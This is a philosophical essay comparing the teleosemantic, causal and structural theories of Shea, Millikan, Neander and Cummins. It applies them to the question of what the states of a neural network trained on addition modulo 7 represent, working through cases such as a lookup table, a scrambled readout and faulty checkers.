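On Shea's account, a match with arithmetic helps fix what the network's states represent only if the network uses that match in a way that explains its success. Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and the later Cummins give structure and success different roles than Shea does.

Millikan's 1984 theory distinguishes the producer of a representation from its consumer. *Teleosemantics* illustrates the consumer's role with vervet monkeys, which run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm call and look up when they hear an eagle alarm call. A call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive. Millikan adds that a representation belongs to a system with a mapping rule. When a honeybee turns its dance by 20°, the direction of the nectar it signals also turns by 20°. Millikan (2021) explains in *Review of Cummins Representations,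 Targets and Attitudes* that the producer must supply something the consumer can read by a definite rule, and that evolution or learning must have designed the consumer to use that rule.

The mapping may do little to fix content. In *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement*, Shea (2013) argues, much as Newman did, that such mappings are easy to find. Seven arbitrary states can be paired with seven residues in 5,040 ways, and under each pairing some operation on the states mirrors addition. Shea concludes that in Millikan's theory the consumer's history alone determines content. If so, the ease of finding mappings is no objection to the theory.

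On Neander's causal theory, a perceptual state represents whatever the perceptual system has the function of responding to by producing that state. Her 2017 book keeps this theory and adds that similarities among states can mirror similarities among the things they represent, which helps fix the contents of some states, including new ones. Neander was mainly concerned with perception, so applying her theory to a network that does addition extends it.

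Cummins's later theory distinguishes a representation's content from its target, which is what it ought to represent on a given occasion. Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, describes a chess program that needs to represent the position after a series of moves. The program instead represents a different position, a stalemate, and so rejects the move it was considering. This is an error because the content doesn't match the target.

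### A table that passes every check

A network could store all 49 sums modulo 7 as separate entries, with its seven number states in no particular order. If success alone fixes content, its state for 3 has the same content as the state for 3 in a network that arranges its numbers in a circle, like a clock. If structure alone fixes content, at most the tokens have numerical content, and the states have none. The same is true of the sums a network memorises before grokking.

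On Shea's account, these states probably represent only tokens. Artiga describes a looser definition of exploiting a structure, which requires only that the match explain how the system uses each state. The table might meet this definition, but the cricket's on–off cell also meets it, so Artiga thinks the definition is too liberal to pick out a distinctive kind of representation. A stricter definition also requires the system to use the relations between its states, which the table doesn't do.

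Millikan's requirement is harder to apply. The table has a mapping rule if a list of separate pairings counts as one. But the bees' rule also covers dances that no bee has performed, while nothing in the table would extend to an eighth state. For Cummins, the target could still be a residue, but an unstructured state would contribute very little content of its own. Millikan's review quotes Cummins's phrase "disappearingly small" to describe the content of detectors that simply light up. Neander's theory, which starts from causes, implies that the state represents the token "3".

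Theories that distinguish the table from the clock have an advantage, because the two networks fail in different ways. Deleting one entry from the table ruins one sum, while damaging a circle in the clock ruins many. A theory that assigns the same contents to both networks has to explain this difference in some other way.

### A clock with a scrambled readout

Suppose we rewire a trained clock's output to swap 0 with 1, 2 with 3, and 4 with 5, and leave 6 alone. Given "3 + 5", the clock still turns to the mark for 1, but the network outputs 0. Only the seven sums that equal 6 come out right, no more than we would expect from guessing.

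If structure fixes content, the state for 3 still means three and the circuit still adds. The argument about crossed display wires in *Interpretational Semantics* implies that even the outputs are correct and people misread them, because the output "0" now means one in this network.

A theory based on current success runs into trouble. Here we assume that the output tokens keep their usual meanings and ask which first number would make each of the network's outputs acceptable:

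| First state | Second number | Clock's total | Output | First number that would make the output right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State for 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| State for 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| State for 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

The state seems to mean two, three or four, depending on its partner. Solving for all the states' contents together doesn't help, because no assignment of residues to the states makes all 49 outputs right. A success theorist could avoid this problem by counting successes during training, before anyone crossed the wires. Shea and Millikan both appeal to history in this way, so they can say that the state's content hasn't changed and the readout is now faulty.

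Cummins reaches the same conclusion without appealing to past success. *More about Error*, a chapter of the 1996 book, distinguishes what a scheme can represent from what a system can do with that scheme. In Galileo's diagrams, areas represent distances, and a body whose acceleration varies gives a figure with a curved side. The area of that figure still represented the distance, even though the standard geometry of the time provided no way to compare it with other areas.

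A later paper that Cummins co-wrote, *Representation and unexploited content*, turns this into an objection to theories like Millikan's by arguing that a theory of content must allow for content that a system cannot currently exploit. The objection is stronger for a clock whose readout has never worked, since that clock has no past successes. If someone then repaired the readout, the network would add at once, and it would be natural to say that its states had represented the numbers all along. Shea or Millikan could reply that the structure existed before the repair but became a representation only when something could use it. This reply is coherent, and the structure would still explain why the repair was enough.

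Millikan, objecting from the other direction, finds it peculiar that on Cummins's theory a representation can be correct even though the system breaks down when using it. The theory allows this because it makes content depend on what a representation is for but not on how its user is supposed to read it. Such a case seems less peculiar when the fault comes after the states in question, as it does here.

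### A checker that rejects a true sum

The checker can also be at fault. Suppose it requires 2 as the answer to "3 + 5" but is right about the other 48 sums, and the network goes on using its clock and answers 1. (Networks have behaved like this after grokking on training data that contained errors.)

When the second number is 5, the checker now never accepts the answer 1. Under ordinary addition, 1 would be right only if the first number were 3, and the checker rejects it in that case. The state for 3 therefore has no success condition when its partner is 5, although it succeeds with the other six partners. A success-only theory can go by the majority, but it then needs a reason to treat the seventh case as an exception rather than part of the content.

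Cummins would separate accuracy from effectiveness. *More about Error* describes a field mouse that needs to recognise hawks quickly. Because crows are much more common than hawks, a fast system that often mistakes crows for hawks is less accurate than a slow, careful one, but it may serve the mouse better. In the next chapter of Cummins's book, a trout could represent an insect's true position above the water by correcting for the way light bends at the surface, but this accuracy would harm it if its jump already made the same correction.

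By this distinction, the clock's answer of 1 is accurate but ineffective, provided that the answer's target is the sum. But if the target comes from the network's function, and the function comes from training with this checker, the target might instead be whatever the checker accepts, and the answer would be an error.

Shea and Millikan have a better reason to discount the exception. Training built the clock because its rotations gave the right answers to other sums, and the rejected sum contributed nothing to that. So the network can represent both inputs accurately and still fail at its task on one sum. None of these theories specifies how many true sums a checker could reject before the task no longer counts as addition.

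### A checker that rewards one more than the sum

In the last case, the checker consistently rewards a + b + 1 modulo 7. It accepts 2 for the inputs 3 and 5. Suppose we now shift every label by one:

| Token | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The inputs 3 and 5 become 4 and 6, and the answer 2 becomes 3. Since 4 + 6 is 10, which is 3 modulo 7, the rewarded answer is now an ordinary sum. The same thing happens for every pair, because

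(a + 1) + (b + 1) = (a + b + 1) + 1

The left side adds the new labels of the two inputs, and the right side is the new label of the rewarded answer. A shift like this turns a different operation into addition, so it isn't one of the relabellings that leave every ordinary sum true.

We can therefore describe the network in two ways. Perhaps the tokens have their usual meanings and the network computes their sum plus one. Or perhaps each token means one more than usual and the network computes an ordinary sum. The structure is the same on both descriptions, so we can't tell from structure alone whether the tokens' meanings or the operation changed.

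Inspecting the circuit would not settle whether the operation or the meaning of the tokens has changed, because the same question arises about the readout. A clock could do this task in two ways. It could place every token one step further round the circle, at both input and output, or it could leave the input hands in their usual places and have the readout choose the token one step beyond the total. The second arrangement looks like a change of operation, but we could equally say that its output tokens mean one less than usual.

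Cummins considers a similar problem in the 1996 book. A chess program that makes a losing move might instead be playing "schess" perfectly, a game in which that move wins. In 1989, Cummins would have accepted both descriptions, each relative to an interpretation. In the later book, Cummins rejects that answer as a defence of theories that identify meaning with use, because the answer allows for error only if the contents have already been fixed in some other way, in which case use doesn't determine them.

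Separating target from content doesn't settle the question either. As Millikan reads the 1996 theory, a representation represents everything it is isomorphic to, so the state for the token "3" represents both three and four. The target would have to determine which of them matters, but the target depends on what the token "3" stands for. Millikan also objects that, without a definite rule for reading it, a data structure could correctly represent any chess position.

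However, Millikan's rule doesn't determine whether the state represents three or four. The state's consumer is the network's later layers, which only have to produce a token the checker accepts. We can explain their success by saying that they read the state as three and add one, or that they read it as four and add normally.

Connecting the network to real quantities could settle whether the operation or the labels have changed. Suppose sensors supply the two tokens by counting apples in two bowls, and the network has to report how many apples are left over after a worker packs them into full boxes of seven. If the bowls hold 3 and 5 apples and the worker always adds one from another bowl, 2 are left over, and the operation has changed. If the sensors instead produce "3" for 4 apples and "5" for 6, and the worker adds none, 3 are left over, so the output "2" is right only if it means three,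 and the labels have changed. Neander's causal theory could use this difference, but the difference isn't available when the network receives only tokens.

This table compares the most natural verdicts on what the state for the token "3" represents. It sets aside relabellings that preserve addition. The entry for Shea assumes that the match with addition, and not just a correlation with tokens, explains the clock's success.

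| Theory | Complete table | Readout scrambled after training | One true sum rejected | a + b + 1 rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structure only | No number | Three | Three | Three or four |
| Success only | Three | No consistent content, unless past successes count | Three, with an unexplained exception | Three or four |
| Shea | Probably the token | Three | Three | Three or four |
| Millikan | Three, if separate pairings count as a rule | Three | Three | Three or four |
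| Neander | The token | The token | The token | The token |
| Cummins (1996) | Almost nothing | Three | Three | Both three and four |

### Does function select anything?

Shea and Millikan use function to choose among the many things a state could match. Cummins argued in 1989 that appealing to function adds nothing. According to *Interpretational Semantics*, one way to understand the use of a result is that the system passes it to another step. But this only gives us a larger computation to interpret, and the rival interpretations extend to it too.

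We can see this by adding a step that doubles the answer of the network trained on a + b + 1. With the usual labels, 3 and 5 give 2, which doubles to 4. With the shifted labels, 4 and 6 give 3, and the next step doubles this and subtracts one to give 5. Since 5 is the shifted label for the token "4", the two readings agree about every token. Each reading also has one slightly awkward step, so simplicity doesn't clearly favour either.

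The other way to understand use is through evolution or learning. Cummins replies that two isomorphic interpretations apply to the same physical states. A state that means three under one interpretation means four under the other, so its effects, and whatever training selected it for, are the same under both.

A defender of function could appeal to explanation. Williams asks which correspondence most directly explains a system's behaviour and quotes Lee and Calder's requirement that success depend on how closely the mechanism resembles the things relevant to the task. This test can separate two structures if researchers can change how well the mechanism matches one without changing how well it matches the other. But it can't separate the two readings of a + b + 1, so Cummins's objection succeeds on this point. If researchers turn the first hand by one step, the state changes from three to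 four on one reading and from four to five on the other, and the answer should rise by one on both.

The function requirement still helps to select vehicles and relations, even though it can't choose between isomorphic contents. Isaac requires us to settle which relations matter before we claim an isomorphism, and Millikan requires the same for parts. A paper map contains indefinitely many sets of parts, and so does a network's activation. Function gives us a reason to choose the positions on the circles that later layers respond to, and to ignore other patterns in the same activations. Cummins grants that an interpretation must cover the whole computation and that this is a nontrivial constraint.

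Training history also can't always settle what a network's states represent. It does distinguish a clock whose readout once worked from one whose readout never did. But two programmers with different intentions could produce the same 49 training examples, one by writing a checker that requires one more than the sum, the other by writing a checker for ordinary addition and then renaming the tokens. These examples would train the same network. If the programmers' intentions decide what its states represent, the content comes from the programmers and not from the network's structure or success.

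History doesn't clearly favour numbers over tokens either. Cummins borrows the philosopher Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies. If flies and small dark particles always occur together in the frog's surroundings, natural selection can't determine which of them the frog represents. The adding network's tokens and the numbers we assign to them occur together just as reliably.

Cummins also objects that theories based on success get the explanation backwards, because an animal's internal map is useful because it matches the terrain. This is a serious problem for a theory that uses only success. If saying that the network's states represent the right numbers just means that they lead to right answers, it can't explain why the network gets those answers. The objection is less of a problem for Shea and Millikan. On their theories, success only helps determine which match fixes what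 the states represent. The match with addition exists whether or not anyone rewards it, and it helps explain why the clock gets unseen sums right.

### Which combination works best?

Millikan requires a rule that the later layers have learned to read, and Shea requires that the match explain success. A theory that combines these requirements seems to need the fewest special choices. It covers both the scrambled readout and the rejected sum, because in both cases the clock still has the structure that training built it to use. A theory based only on success needs one rule about which successes count and another about exceptions, while one based only on structure needs a further reason to compare one set of relations and not another. Cummins's distinction easily allows for a clock with accurate states and wrong outputs, but in a network like this the targets would have to come from training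 too.

The combination has drawbacks. It implies that a state has no content until something can use it. It also makes content depend on the past, which raises the problem of Swampman, philosophers' example of a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a person created by chance when lightning strikes a swamp. Similarly, if a network's random starting weights happened to match those of a trained clock, it would add perfectly, but its states would represent nothing. The states of an ordinary copy of the trained network would still have content, because its weights come from the original. A theory based on structure alone would treat all three networks alike, and many people will find that more plausible.

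The combination also doesn't settle whether "3" means three or four when the checker rewards a + b + 1. We would need a further preference to decide. If we prefer familiar operations, we could take the network to be adding and "3" to mean four, but if we prefer familiar labels, we could take "3" to mean three and the network to be doing something other than adding.
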